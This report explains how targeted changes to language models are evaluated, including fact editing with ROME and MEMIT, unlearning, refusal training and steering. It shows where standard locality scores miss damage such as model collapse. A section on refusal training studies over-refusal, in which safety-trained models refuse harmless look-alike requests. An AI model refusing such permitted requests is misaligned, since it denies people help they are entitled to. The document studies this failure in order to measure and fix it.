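# When the score for a targeted change to an AI model misses its main failure

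## How a targeted change to a model is scored, and when the score is blind

A large language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. After training, developers often want to change one thing about it, such as an outdated fact, a body of knowledge it should not have, its response to harmful requests, or a trait like its tone. Such a change, called a targeted intervention, should alter its target and leave everything else alone, and developers use scores to check both. In several fields, researchers later found that a standard score had missed the failure the method was most likely to cause.

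### What the interventions change

A language model takes a stretch of text and outputs a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the phrase "So long and thanks for". The model in their figure gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write a sentence, the program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and computes new probabilities for the next one.

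The model computes those probabilities using its weights and activations. Weights are numbers learned in training, often billions of them, and they stay the same from one input to the next. Activations are the intermediate values that the model computes, layer by layer, from the weights and a particular input.

Fact editing rewrites a single association, usually in the weights. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) showed how to alter one layer of a model so that the model places Seattle's Space Needle in Paris. Unlearning removes the influence of chosen training data (the forget set) and keeps that of other data (the retain set). *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) defines the ideal result of unlearning as a model with the same output probabilities as one retrained without the forget set.

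Refusal training continues a model's training on harmful requests paired with refusals, often mixed with harmless requests paired with answers. *RISA* (2026), a paper on calibrating refusals, expresses the goal by labelling every prompt 1 if the model should refuse and 0 if it should answer. Steering changes the model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights, typically by adding a vector, a list of numbers that pushes the model toward some behaviour. The size of that vector is the steering strength. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) list being able to adjust this strength as one of the method's advantages.

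### Efficacy, locality and retention

Efficacy is how fully the intended change took place. Locality, which editing papers also call specificity, is how far behaviour outside the target stayed the same. Retention, which unlearning papers also call utility, is how far general ability or other knowledge survived, usually measured on a benchmark. An off-target effect is any change in behaviour that the developer did not intend. Each field has its own way of measuring efficacy and what was preserved.

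| Intervention | Efficacy | Locality or retention | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact editing | Accuracy on the edited statement | Accuracy on an unrelated fact | Meng and colleagues |
| Unlearning | How little the model still reveals of the forget set | Performance on everything else | Ren and colleagues |
| Refusal training | Share of harmful prompts that the model refuses (correct refusal rate) | Share of harmless but sensitive prompts that it refuses (over-refusal rate, lower is better) | *RISA* |
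| Steering | A judge's rating, from 0 to 2, of how clearly the target concept appears | Loss of language quality, ability or safety against the unsteered model on the same prompts | Yang and colleagues |

These conventions are still in use. *SCAN* (2026), a paper on making many edits to one model over time, reports reliability (its name for efficacy), generality (whether the edit holds when the question is reworded), and locality. It also reports general ability on tests such as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects.

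Efficacy is the easier of the two to measure because the developer knows what the intervention was supposed to change and can test that directly. Meng and colleagues used 10,000 test records, each with one statement to edit, a paraphrase of it and one unrelated statement. Accuracy on the edited statements rose from 22.2% in the original 1.5-billion-weight GPT-2 XL to 99.8% after editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reached 99.6%, so efficacy alone barely distinguished the two methods.

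Locality is a harder quantity. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, write it as an average over every input outside the scope of the edit:

Loc = the share of inputs x, outside the scope of the edit, for which f\*(x) = f(x)

Here f is the original model and f\* the edited one. Nobody can compute this number, because the set of possible inputs is enormous or even infinite. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 ten-token prompts. Researchers therefore measure agreement on a sample of out-of-scope inputs. Some choose difficult inputs. For SERAC, an editing method that Wang and colleagues describe, the developers picked out-of-scope prompts close in meaning to the edited one, where spillover seemed most likely.

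The kinds of prompts in a test can matter more than their number. If an off-target effect touches one prompt in 10,000, a random test of 1,000 prompts will miss it about 90% of the time, and a much larger random test will usually catch it. But no number of prompts will help if the tester draws them only from a kind of text where the effect never occurs. For example, a tester who uses only arithmetic problems will not find out that a model has started to turn away questions about medication. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) makes this a condition of measurement, stating that a side effect is observable only where the affected behaviour can appear.

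A locality score also needs a reference model to compare against. For editing and steering, this is normally the same model before the change. For unlearning, the ideal reference is a model that never trained on the removed data, but people use unlearning largely to avoid training such a model. Many unlearning methods instead use the original model as the reference for material that should be kept.

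### KL divergence

Checking whether two models give the same answer throws away most of what they output. Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares the whole distributions. For distributions P and Q over the same outcomes it is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

with the sum running over all outcomes x. It is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise.

Take a question with two possible answers. The reference model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and "no" 0.1; after an intervention the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. The divergence of the changed model from the reference is

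0.6 · ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 · ln(0.4/0.1) ≈ −0.24 + 0.55 = 0.31.

Swapping the two models in the formula gives about 0.23, so a reported figure means little unless the paper states the direction. "Yes" is still the more likely answer after the intervention, so a score that compares only the most likely answers would show no change on this question. But a user whose replies are sampled would now get "no" four times as often.

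KL divergence has the same sampling problem, because somebody still has to choose the prompts. When Meng and colleagues edited a model, they penalised divergence from the unchanged model on prompts such as "Space Needle is a", to preserve the model's general idea of the subject. Ren and colleagues describe unlearning methods that penalise divergence on the retain set during training. A low value on that set afterwards is weak evidence about other text, because the method trained the model to keep it low. Averaging can also hide damage. If the divergence is 0.31 on one prompt in a thousand and zero on the rest, the mean is about 0.0003.

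### When a score is blind

A score M is blind to a failure F when a model has F but its score still falls within the normal range, which is the set of values M takes on models without F.

The clearest case is a system that refuses every request, which has a correct refusal rate of 100% on harmful prompts. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) call such a model "perfectly harmless but also completely useless" in *XSTEST*, a test suite for needless refusals. A system that complies with every request would get a perfect score on the suite's 250 safe prompts, so they added 200 unsafe prompts as contrasts, many of which differ from a safe prompt by only a few words.

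Whether a score detects damage depends largely on how wide a range the tester treats as normal, and with a wide enough range, any score will miss almost any damage. For example, if undamaged copies of a model vary by a full point on a benchmark, a half-point loss falls within the normal range and goes undetected.

Independent researcher Priyanka Bajaj published a broader definition in *Evaluation Blindness* in August 2026. Under this definition, a system shows evaluation blindness when it is failing, its measured value is indistinguishable (up to a tolerance) from that of a working system, and no auxiliary signal reveals the failure. The last condition means that the definition considers all the measures in use, not just a single score. Bajaj calls a failure detectable if at least one of those measures leaves its normal range. If a team tracks only correct refusals, it can't detect the failure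 of the system that refuses everything until it adds the over-refusal rate, even though the system itself stays the same.

Whether a failure is hidden depends on which measures are in use. Bajaj cites Pandey's 2026 study of AI agents, in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five evaluation windows while the diversity of the outputs fell by a factor of 6.5. That drop would be hidden from anyone who wasn't tracking diversity.

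Bajaj also separates two kinds of blindness. Blindness is structural if no measure of the available signals could distinguish the failing system from a working one, and incidental if some measure could but nobody uses it. An incidental gap needs one more monitor, such as the filter for personal data that nobody had configured in Bajaj's example. A structural gap needs a new kind of signal, such as ratings from human judges.

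Whether blindness is structural or incidental depends largely on what an evaluator can access. If the earlier shift from 0.9 to 0.6 leaves the most likely answer to every prompt unchanged, an outsider who receives only that answer cannot detect the shift, however they analyse the replies. Their blindness is structural. It is only incidental for a developer who can read the probabilities but has not looked at them.

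Even Bajaj's leading case is hard to classify as structural or incidental blindness. Bajaj reports that TRL, Hugging Face's open-source library for training models by reinforcement learning, used an average over a whole sequence where the method requires a separate ratio for each token. Loss, reward and benchmark results all looked healthy, and a contributor found the error by comparing the code with a published specification. Bajaj classes the blindness as structural, but the same paper lists an audit of the per-token ratios as another way to find the error. Anyone running the training could compute those ratios, which would make the blindness incidental.

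### Characteristic failures and ordinary bugs

Correcting the faulty line in TRL removes the failure and leaves the training method otherwise unchanged. A characteristic failure is one that a method is prone to because of how it works, so even a flawless implementation can produce it.

Engineers make a related distinction between systematic and random failures. Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, defines a *systematic failure* (2014) as one tied deterministically to a cause that can be removed only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or the like. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Failures and Failure Classification*, contrast this with random hardware failure, which occurs at an unpredictable time as a component degrades. The parallel is imperfect because an engineer would also call a coding error systematic, because it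 recurs whenever the same conditions do. A characteristic failure, however, has to be caused by the method itself, so a developer has some chance of anticipating it before measuring anything.

Over-refusal, the refusal of a request that the model should have answered, fits this description. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) examines why it appears even when the training data is labelled correctly. Training changes a model's weights along gradients, the directions that make the desired response more likely. In Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat, the gradients from different harmful requests closely resembled one another, so their effects accumulated. They also aligned better with the gradient that would teach the model to refuse a harmless request that looked similar than with the one that would teach it to answer. Learning to refuse questions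 about killing a person can therefore make the model more likely to refuse a question about how to kill a Python process.

Chen and colleagues prove that a small training step has this effect on a look-alike prompt whenever the pull along the shared refusal directions outweighs the influence of all other directions. They argue that this condition is likely to hold but don't show that it always does. To prevent the effect, they remove the shared refusal directions from the training updates that come from look-alike prompts, and add a training term that pushes the model's internal representations of harmful and look-alike requests apart. Without a correction like this, training that raises the correct refusal rate can also increase over-refusals, and a developer who tracks only that rate won't see them.

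## Editing facts: locality tests that barely register off-target change

Fact editing characteristically fails by changing a language model's answers about other subjects. This can happen because the model does not store each fact separately, so an edit changes weights that it also uses for those subjects. Since 2022, a common test for this failure has compared only the probabilities of the old and new answers. A model's output on unrelated prompts can change a great deal without reversing which of the two is more probable.

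### How ROME and MEMIT rewrite a fact

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), the method used to make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, alters a single weight matrix, W, in a middle layer. Meng and colleagues treat this matrix as a store of keys and values. A key, k, is the vector of activations that enters W as the model processes the end of a subject's name. The value, Wk, is the output vector, which encodes what the model has learned about that subject. To change a fact, ROME changes W so that one key produces a different value.

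It first finds the Space Needle's key, k\*, by averaging the activations over 50 short random texts that end with the name. It then searches for a value, v\*, that leads the model to predict "Paris". Finally it replaces W with

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Here v\* − Wk\* is the gap between the value the editor wants and the value W currently returns. C is the sum of kkᵀ over keys from a sample of Wikipedia text, so it reflects the directions in which the model's existing keys tend to point. C⁻¹ is its inverse, and ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. Of all the matrices that map k\* exactly to v\*, Ŵ changes the layer's output for existing keys the least.

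ROME writes one fact at a time, and its results deteriorate after a few dozen edits to the same model. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced MEMIT, which writes thousands of facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. ROME insists that the layer return the new value exactly. MEMIT relaxes this to a least-squares target, as *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains. In each layer, it looks for the change Δ to the matrix W that minimises

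Σᵢ ‖(W + Δ)kᵢ − mᵢ‖² + λ · meanⱼ ‖Δkⱼ‖²

The double bars denote the length of a vector. In the first term, kᵢ is the key for edit i and mᵢ is the value the layer should return for it, so the term is small when the edits succeed. In the second term, the kⱼ are keys from Wikipedia text, which stand in for everything the model should keep. This term is small when Δ barely changes the layer's output for those keys. The number λ sets the weight of this preservation term. It is typically 15,000, which has the same effect as assuming that the layer already holds 15,000 associations worth protecting.

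The minimum has an exact formula:

Δ = RKᵀ(λC + KKᵀ)⁻¹

The columns of K are the keys kᵢ, the columns of M are the values mᵢ, and R = M − WK is the gap that the edits have to close. C is now the average of kkᵀ over the Wikipedia keys instead of the sum.

A example with single numbers in place of matrices shows the role of λ. If an edit has key 2, a gap of 6 and C = 1, then Δ = 12/(λ + 4). When λ is 0, Δ is 3 and the output for this key rises by the full 6. When λ is 4, Δ is 1.5 and the output rises by only 3. Raising λ therefore reduces the change to outputs for other keys but also weakens the edit. This conflict is milder in a real layer, which has thousands of dimensions, because an edit can use directions that few other keys share.

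### The CounterFact test

Meng and colleagues first tested the editing method ROME on 10,000 records from ZsRE, a collection of factual questions. Accuracy on unrelated questions was between 23.2% and 24.9% for all seven editing methods, compared with 24.2% for the unedited GPT-2 XL. They warned that this score was "not a sensitive measure of model damage" because the questions were drawn from a huge space of possible facts, while an edit is most likely to have unintended effects on closely related subjects.

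They built CounterFact to look there. It holds 21,919 false statements to write into a model, each with ten prompts about neighbours, meaning other subjects for which the old answer is also true. One record turns the American footballer Percy Snow from a linebacker into a goaltender. Among its neighbour prompts is "Clay Matthews Jr. plays as", because Matthews was a linebacker too. The edited model passes on this prompt if it still gives "linebacker" a higher probability than "goaltender":

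P(old answer) > P(new answer)

The contrast score is the percentage of neighbour prompts on which the model passes. It works well when the new answer spreads to the neighbours. Unedited GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, scored 83.0. After ordinary fine-tuning on the new fact, it scored 10.3 because it gave the new answer for nearly everyone. After ROME, it scored 78.9.

The score is much less informative when probability drains away from the old answer and goes somewhere other than the new one. Suppose an edit has this effect on the Matthews prompt:

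| Answer | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Old ("linebacker") | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| New ("goaltender") | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| All others | 0.39 | 0.91 |

The model still passes, since 0.05 is more than 0.04, even though the old answer has lost most of its probability. The KL divergence, with the unedited model first, is

0.60 · ln(0.60/0.05) + 0.01 · ln(0.01/0.04) + 0.39 · ln(0.39/0.91) ≈ 1.49 − 0.01 − 0.33 = 1.15

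in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Lumping all the other answers together can only make the divergence look smaller than it is.

Meng and colleagues also reported the average of P(old) − P(new), which falls from 0.59 to 0.01 in this example and so would have shown the damage. But it would not show changes among the other answers, which usually hold most of the probability. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) found in *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* that unedited GPT-J gave the old answer an average probability of only 6% on neighbour prompts.

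### Putting the edited fact into the prompt

The first major challenge to CounterFact came from *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues, 2023), which reported that edited models went wrong when the text mentioned the edited subject. In one example, the researchers used ROME to edit a small GPT-2 model so that it placed the Louvre in Rome. If the prompt mentioned the Louvre, the edited model completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome". CounterFact's neighbour prompts rarely mention the edited subject, so they rarely trigger this failure.

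Their version, CounterFact+, puts the edited statement in front of each neighbour prompt. After an edit that makes English the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux, for example, the model reads a sentence saying so and then has to complete "The native language of Montesquieu is". They tested ROME, MEMIT and a constrained form of fine-tuning, making one edit at a time. These are the contrast scores for GPT-J:

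| Model | CounterFact | CounterFact+ |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 83 | 63 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 79 | 54 |
| ROME | 79 | 33 |
| MEMIT | 82 | 40 |

The unedited model also drops by 20 points, which complicates the comparison. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues suggest that recency bias, the tendency of language models to repeat recent text from their input, may be responsible. Comparing each edited model with the unedited one on the same prompts roughly allows for this. On CounterFact, MEMIT trails by 1 point, and fine-tuning and ROME by 4 each. On CounterFact+, fine-tuning trails by 9 points, MEMIT by 23 and ROME by 30, so recency bias alone can't explain the result. The best of the three methods also changes from MEMIT on the old prompts to fine-tuning on the new ones.

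Wang and colleagues repeated the exercise with 1,683 facts and added questions about other properties of the edited subject. For instance, after using ROME to change the model's location for the Eiffel Tower to New York, they asked it what colour the tower was. GPT-J's ordinary neighbourhood score fell from 82.4 to 79.5, but its score on other properties of the edited subject fell from 79.7 to 11.9, often because it answered an unrelated question with the new location.

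They traced much of the problem to attention, the mechanism a model uses to draw on earlier words. The edited model attended too strongly to the edited subject. When they restored the original attention weights in ten consecutive layers, the probability of the wrong answer fell by 54.0% on one of their two tests and by 89.6% on the other.

All of these tests still compare the old answer with the new one, so a tester can uncover a lot of damage just by changing the prompts. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) describes an editing system that makes its change only if the prompt contains the edited subject's name. In a sample of 100 edits, the system made its change on every edit prompt and every paraphrase, but on just 0.2% of the standard neighbour prompts. It scored a perfect 100 for efficacy, paraphrases and neighbours, but a neighbour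 score obtained this way measures almost nothing about what the edit does once it is active.

### Comparing the edited model with the original

In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found three faults in scores that rely on a dataset's reference answers.

The reference answer in a locality test may never have been the model's answer. Liu and colleagues put 2,000 of ZsRE's locality questions to an unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, and used a small OpenAI model to judge the replies. Only about 33% agreed with the dataset, compared with 51% on CounterFact. Of the ZsRE replies that agreed, just 0.5% matched the reference wording, since a reply of "MIT" fails if the reference is "Massachusetts Institute of Technology".

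Some answers are easy to complete whatever the question. After "Massachusetts", a model will often predict "Institute of Technology". The usual locality score on ZsRE is the percentage of the reference answer's tokens that the model ranks first when given the correct tokens before them. Unedited Llama-3 scored 40.6 on questions where it agreed with the dataset and 37.6 on those where it didn't. Knowing the fact therefore made little difference to the score. On CounterFact, the contrast score was 97.6 where the model agreed with the dataset and still 81.2 where it didn't.

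The last fault, which the linebacker example shows, is that each prompt is scored only as pass or fail, so a shift that doesn't cross the threshold doesn't change the score.

Liu and colleagues propose dropping the reference answers and comparing the edited model directly with the unedited one. They take each model's probabilities for the next token at the end of each question, then measure the KL divergence between the two distributions and the overlap between the two models' k most likely tokens, with k set to 1, 5 or 10. For k = 1, the overlap is the percentage of questions on which both models have the same top choice, or top-1 agreement.

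To compare the old and new measures, they varied the strength of MEMIT's preservation term. They wrote 2,000 CounterFact facts into Llama-3 in a single batch, with λ at five settings from 150 to 1,500,000:

| λ | Contrast score | KL divergence | Top-1 agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 89.3 | 0 | 100 |
| 1,500,000 | 89.7 | 0.015 | 95.4 |
| 150,000 | 89.2 | 0.127 | 86.5 |
| 15,000 | 87.7 | 0.431 | 76.8 |
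| 1,500 | 87.2 | 0.539 | 74.3 |
| 150 | 87.1 | 0.552 | 74.1 |

At the usual setting of 15,000, the model's top choice changed on almost a quarter of the prompts, but the contrast score fell by only 1.6 points. Across the five settings, the contrast score ranged from 87.1 to 89.7 and top-1 agreement from 74.1 to 95.4.

Liu and colleagues say that the older scores correlate only weakly with the strength of preservation, but this is too harsh for the contrast score. They measure the correlation with Kendall's τ, which compares how two rankings order each pair of items and runs from −1 (every pair reversed) to 1 (every pair the same). The contrast score's τ was 0.87. It ranked all five edited models correctly relative to each other, and the only pair it misordered was the unedited model and the most gently edited one. Its weakness was that the differences were so small. A drop of 1.6 points may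 well exceed sampling error, which was about half a point in the CounterFact+ study, but a reader would probably consider it negligible.

The score changed more on other models. In the same sweep, it fell from 85.5 to 68.5 on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, and from 77.8 to 68.4 on GPT-2 XL. Top-1 agreement fell further, from 92.4 to 53.8 on Qwen and from 95.6 to 57.9 on GPT-2 XL. Anyone testing those two models with the old score would still have seen a problem.

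The ZsRE score has a more serious problem, because it mostly rose as preservation weakened, when it should have fallen. Unedited Llama-3 scored 38.5. With λ at 15,000, the edited model scored 43.4, even though its top choice matched the original's on only 43.6% of questions. At the weakest setting, the match rate was down to 29.4%, and the score was still 42.9. Liu and colleagues report a τ of 0.60 for this score but leave out the sign, so the direction has to be read from their figures.

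They don't establish why. Making 2,000 edits in the same question-and-answer format may teach the model to reply in the short style of the reference answers. The share of replies that exactly matched the reference wording did rise, from 0.2% to 5.2% at the usual setting.

### Ranking the methods

These scores matter most when researchers use them to choose between editing methods. AlphaEdit, for example, drops MEMIT's preservation term and confines each edit to directions that should leave existing keys unaffected. On Llama-3 and CounterFact, the two methods had nearly equal contrast scores (87.2 for AlphaEdit and 87.7 for MEMIT), but AlphaEdit had lower top-1 agreement (71.2 against 76.8) and higher KL divergence (0.63 against 0.43). In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) later took the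 same measurements on a sample of 200 edits and got almost the same values, with agreement of 71.4 for AlphaEdit and 77.4 for MEMIT.

On ZsRE, the old token score can rank the wrong method first. Of the ten methods Liu and colleagues compared, AdaEdit had the highest token score, 48.0, but its top choice matched the original model's on only 13.8% of questions. MEMIT had a lower token score, 43.3, but its top choice matched on 46.0% of questions.

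If locality is a property of the method, methods should rank similarly on both datasets. Liu and colleagues calculated the rank correlation τ between the two rankings of the ten methods. It averaged 0.10 for the old scores and 0.82 for the new ones. The gap is real, but these averages overstate it because the new measures are the same on both datasets, while one of the two old figures, −0.09, compares the contrast score on CounterFact with the token score on ZsRE. The other old figure, 0.28, uses exact wording on both datasets, so it is the fairer one to compare with 0.82.

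A stable ranking also doesn't prove that a measure is good, because a method that does very little will look local on any measure of change. Locality therefore means little unless efficacy is reported with it. WISE, a method that stores edits in extra memory, had the highest top-1 agreement on CounterFact, 97.7, but its edit success rate was only 18.0%, compared with 7.6% for the unedited model.

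### How far the criticism holds

The contrast score does drop when damage is severe. RLedit, another of the ten methods, lowered it from 89.3 to 49.2 on CounterFact, where its top-1 agreement was 2.6. A model that had lost its knowledge and was choosing at random would favour the old answer about half the time, so it would score about 50. The score falls far below 50 only if the model comes to favour the new answer, as it did after fine-tuning. The ZsRE token score reflected almost none of RLedit's damage, falling from 38.6 to 36.7 while top-1 agreement was 1.7.

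Using λ as a yardstick is also open to question. The preservation term limits changes inside certain layers for keys from Wikipedia, and later layers may amplify or dampen those changes before they reach the output. Liu and colleagues accept that the term's strength does not uniquely determine locality. When they cut λ from 1,500 to 150 on Qwen and ZsRE, KL divergence fell slightly instead of rising, from 5.02 to 4.76. The comparison is also somewhat circular, because the preservation term penalises departures from the original model and the new measures count those departures, so the two were likely to agree. In the MEMIT experiments on GPT-J, Meng and colleagues had earlier found that the older score rose steadily as λ increased.

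The new measures compare the original and edited models on only one token. Both models can begin a reply with "He" and then say different things about Clay Matthews, and a comparison at the end of the question would show no change. The measures can also show a change when both answers are correct, for example if the original model starts its answers with "The" and the edited one goes straight to the name. If the edits taught the model this shorter style, that could account for some of the low agreement on ZsRE. Top-1 agreement can also change when two tokens were nearly tied before the edit. Liu and colleagues did not have people or another model judge how many of the changes were harmful, so 76.8% agreement does not mean that 23.2% of answers got worse.

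An edit should also change some related facts. If it moves a player to a new team, facts that depend on the team should change, but the player's nationality should not. Huang and colleagues score these two groups separately. Across five editing methods on GPT-J, an average of 62.5% of the facts that should have changed with the edit did so, while 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same went from right to wrong. Averaging divergence over both groups would count the correct changes as damage.

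The same issue arises at the edited prompt, where the edit is meant to change the model's answer. *KLOD* (Jeong, Kim and Kang, 2026) therefore removes the new answer from both distributions, rescales the rest to add up to 1 and measures the KL divergence between them. After 3,000 edits to Llama-3, the paper's own method had a full divergence of 4.94 at the edited answers but only 0.15 with the new answer removed, so nearly all of the shift was intended. A competing fine-tuning method had divergences of 15.94 and 8.97. It succeeded on 99.8% of its edits but kept only 1.9% of the original model's predictions on unrelated prompts.

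Editing research has not settled on a replacement. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (February 2026) still uses the contrast score on CounterFact and the reference answers on ZsRE. In June, Huang and colleagues reported KL divergence and top-k overlap alongside the older scores. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (November 2026) defines locality as keeping the probability of the model's original output unchanged. That measure would detect the fall from 0.60 to 0.05 in the linebacker example, but not probability shifting among the other answers.

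## Editing in use: tests that miss model collapse and failure in free generation

The tests described so far, old and new, check only a few tokens of output right after an edit. Users also need an edited model to keep working as a whole, write its own answers, and retain its edits if a developer trains it further. The standard tests measured none of this, and edited models have failed at all three.

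### Single edits that ruin a model

Yang, Sun and colleagues found in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024) that a single ROME edit can leave a language model unable to write coherent text. They applied each edit in CounterFact to a fresh copy of the model. Of these edits, 77 ruined GPT-2 XL, 85 ruined GPT-J and 21 ruined Meta's Llama-2-7B. One of the edits that ruined GPT-2 XL was meant to make it name IBM as the creator of the game Minecraft.

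The worst edit to GPT-J lowered its score on PIQA, a two-choice test of everyday physical reasoning, from 75.4% to 51.9%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Its score on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, fell from 61.4% to zero.

Running such benchmarks after every edit takes too long, so the researchers searched for ruined models with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts real text. For a text of N tokens it is

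PPL = exp( −(1/N) · Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

where p is the probability the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. If a model gives three tokens the probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, the perplexity is 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Lower is better. On a sample of 50 sentences, unedited GPT-J had a perplexity of about 50 and the worst edited copy about 184,000. Yang and colleagues counted a model as collapsed if its perplexity passed 1,000.

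To test perplexity as a warning sign, they prepared 23 edited versions of each of the three models, with perplexities from the original level up to about 50,000, and ran benchmarks on all of them. Higher perplexity went with lower scores on every task. This supports using perplexity to warn of drastic damage, which is all they proposed. A correlation over so wide a range is little evidence that perplexity detects mild damage. The study also used perplexity to search for harmful edits, so it could not have found edits that ruined a model without raising its perplexity.

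The usual scores gave no such warning. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with two edits to GPT-2 XL:

| Edit | Locality | Perplexity | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker of the product Motion: Apple → Microsoft | 1 | 6,275 | 54.6% |
| Headquarters of Vanderbilt University: Nashville → Toronto | 0 | 68 | 70.8% |

The collapsed model gets a perfect locality score, while the working model gets zero. The researchers attribute this to the small number of questions behind each score and to how easy it is to complete a few tokens. A fluency measure based on repeated phrases did little better, because a collapsed model can produce nonsense without repeating itself.

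Averaging hid the rest of the damage because the 85 edits that ruined GPT-J make up 0.4% of CounterFact. Even if locality had dropped from perfect to zero after every one of them, the average would have fallen by only 0.4 points.

Yang and colleagues then made edits in sequence, using the 107 records that had caused at least one model to collapse. They tested four editing methods on three models, and ten of the twelve combinations collapsed in fewer than 60 edits. MEMIT on GPT-2 XL did not collapse, but only 23 of its 107 edits took effect. Fine-tuning on GPT-J stayed under the collapse threshold, although perplexity rose fivefold. In contrast, ROME edits on 107 ordinary records did little harm to Llama-2-7B, whose PIQA score fell from 78.5% to 78.0%.

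### The bug behind the single-edit collapses

Most of these single-edit collapses came from an inconsistency in ROME's published code. ROME divides its update by (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*, where k\* is the subject's key averaged over several lead-in texts. Yang, Sun and colleagues showed in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024) that the code used this averaged key in one place and the subject's key without any lead-in text in another. When the two keys are very different, the divisor can be close to zero, which makes the update enormous. In GPT-J, the divisor averaged 12.78 for ordinary edits and 0.04 for those that caused collapse.

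The keys differ most when the subject is a single token at the start of the prompt, such as "Minecraft". GPT-style models process each token using only the tokens before it, and the first token has none. Its activations are unlike those of any later token, so a key taken there barely resembles one taken after other text. Llama 2 normally avoids this problem because it places a special token at the start of every input. Llama 2's 21 cases involve subjects ending in a full stop, such as "Clint Murchison, Jr.", and remain unexplained.

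Using the averaged key in both places reduced the highest perplexity after any of GPT-J's ruinous edits from about 25,900 to 52. But only 30.6% of those edits then took effect, and only 5.2% of the ones on GPT-2 XL, because the test prompts still began with the subject and so produced the unaveraged key. Putting random text in front of the test prompts raised both figures to 100%.

ROME's formula uses the same key throughout, so an implementation bug caused this collapse, not the method itself. *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) independently found the same inconsistency, and its corrected version made 5,000 successive edits to GPT-J without destroying the model's general abilities.

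### Collapse over long sequences

Long sequences of edits can make a model fail even when the code is correct, and this is closer to a characteristic failure of editing. Each edit adds a change to the same weight matrices. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* derives how large these matrices can become in the worst case. Their size can grow in proportion to the number of edits if a method ignores its earlier edits, but at most logarithmically if it protects both those edits and the model's original knowledge. In the paper's tests on Llama-3, MEMIT, which ignores earlier edits, and AlphaEdit, which protects them and the original knowledge, both failed within about 2,000 edits made one at a time.

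The paper's remedy keeps a running sum over the keys of past edits and measures each new gap against the original weights. After each edit, the weight matrix is the same, apart from rounding errors, as if all the edits so far had been made in a single batch, provided that edits in one layer do not alter the targets in the next. The change to the weights then stays below a fixed limit. On Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, accuracy on the MMLU exam was 72.5% after 1,000 edits and 70.5% after 10,000, while edit success fell from 98.8% to 91.3%. Locality on CounterFact was 11.3% and then 8.8%, but these figures are hard to interpret without the unedited model's score.

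Other repairs address the accumulation in different ways. *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation* (Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues, 2025) limits the growth of the weights directly and stops optimising each edit early. It reports 10,000 edits with no loss on downstream tasks. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) protects the directions in which a weight matrix acts most strongly, and largely preserves general ability through 20,000 edits. *More Edits, More Stable* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) rescales the gradients behind each edit using running averages from earlier edits. The edited Llama-3 stayed near its original scores on five language tests through 30,000 edits.

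The largest number of edits comes from ordinary fine-tuning. Earlier editing studies trained a model on one fact until it had learned it, then moved to the next, so later facts overwrote earlier ones. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, instead made repeated passes over the whole set of edits. With 1,000 ZsRE facts and Llama-3-8B, this change alone raised the success of one fine-tuning method from 75.3% to 99.7%. After also switching to small batches and choosing better layers to train, they reached 100,000 edits without sacrificing general ability. However, the developer has to keep the old edits and train on them again when new ones arrive.

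So collapse is avoidable, but common methods can still cause it at their published settings. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (Anand, 2026) tested five combinations of model and method, with 1,000 edits each, and three fell to about the level of guessing on MMLU. AlphaEdit on Qwen2.5-7B scored 27.5%, compared with 62.75% for the unedited model and 25% for guessing. Throughout, edit success stayed at 100% and locality looked normal. Anand estimated a statistic used by MEMIT and AlphaEdit from a smaller sample than usual, which may have contributed to the damage but doesn't explain why the scores didn't reflect it.

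### Teacher forcing

Even when editing does not cause a model to collapse, the standard test can overstate how well the edit worked. Many tests use teacher forcing, which means they give the model the correct earlier tokens of the answer as it predicts the next one.

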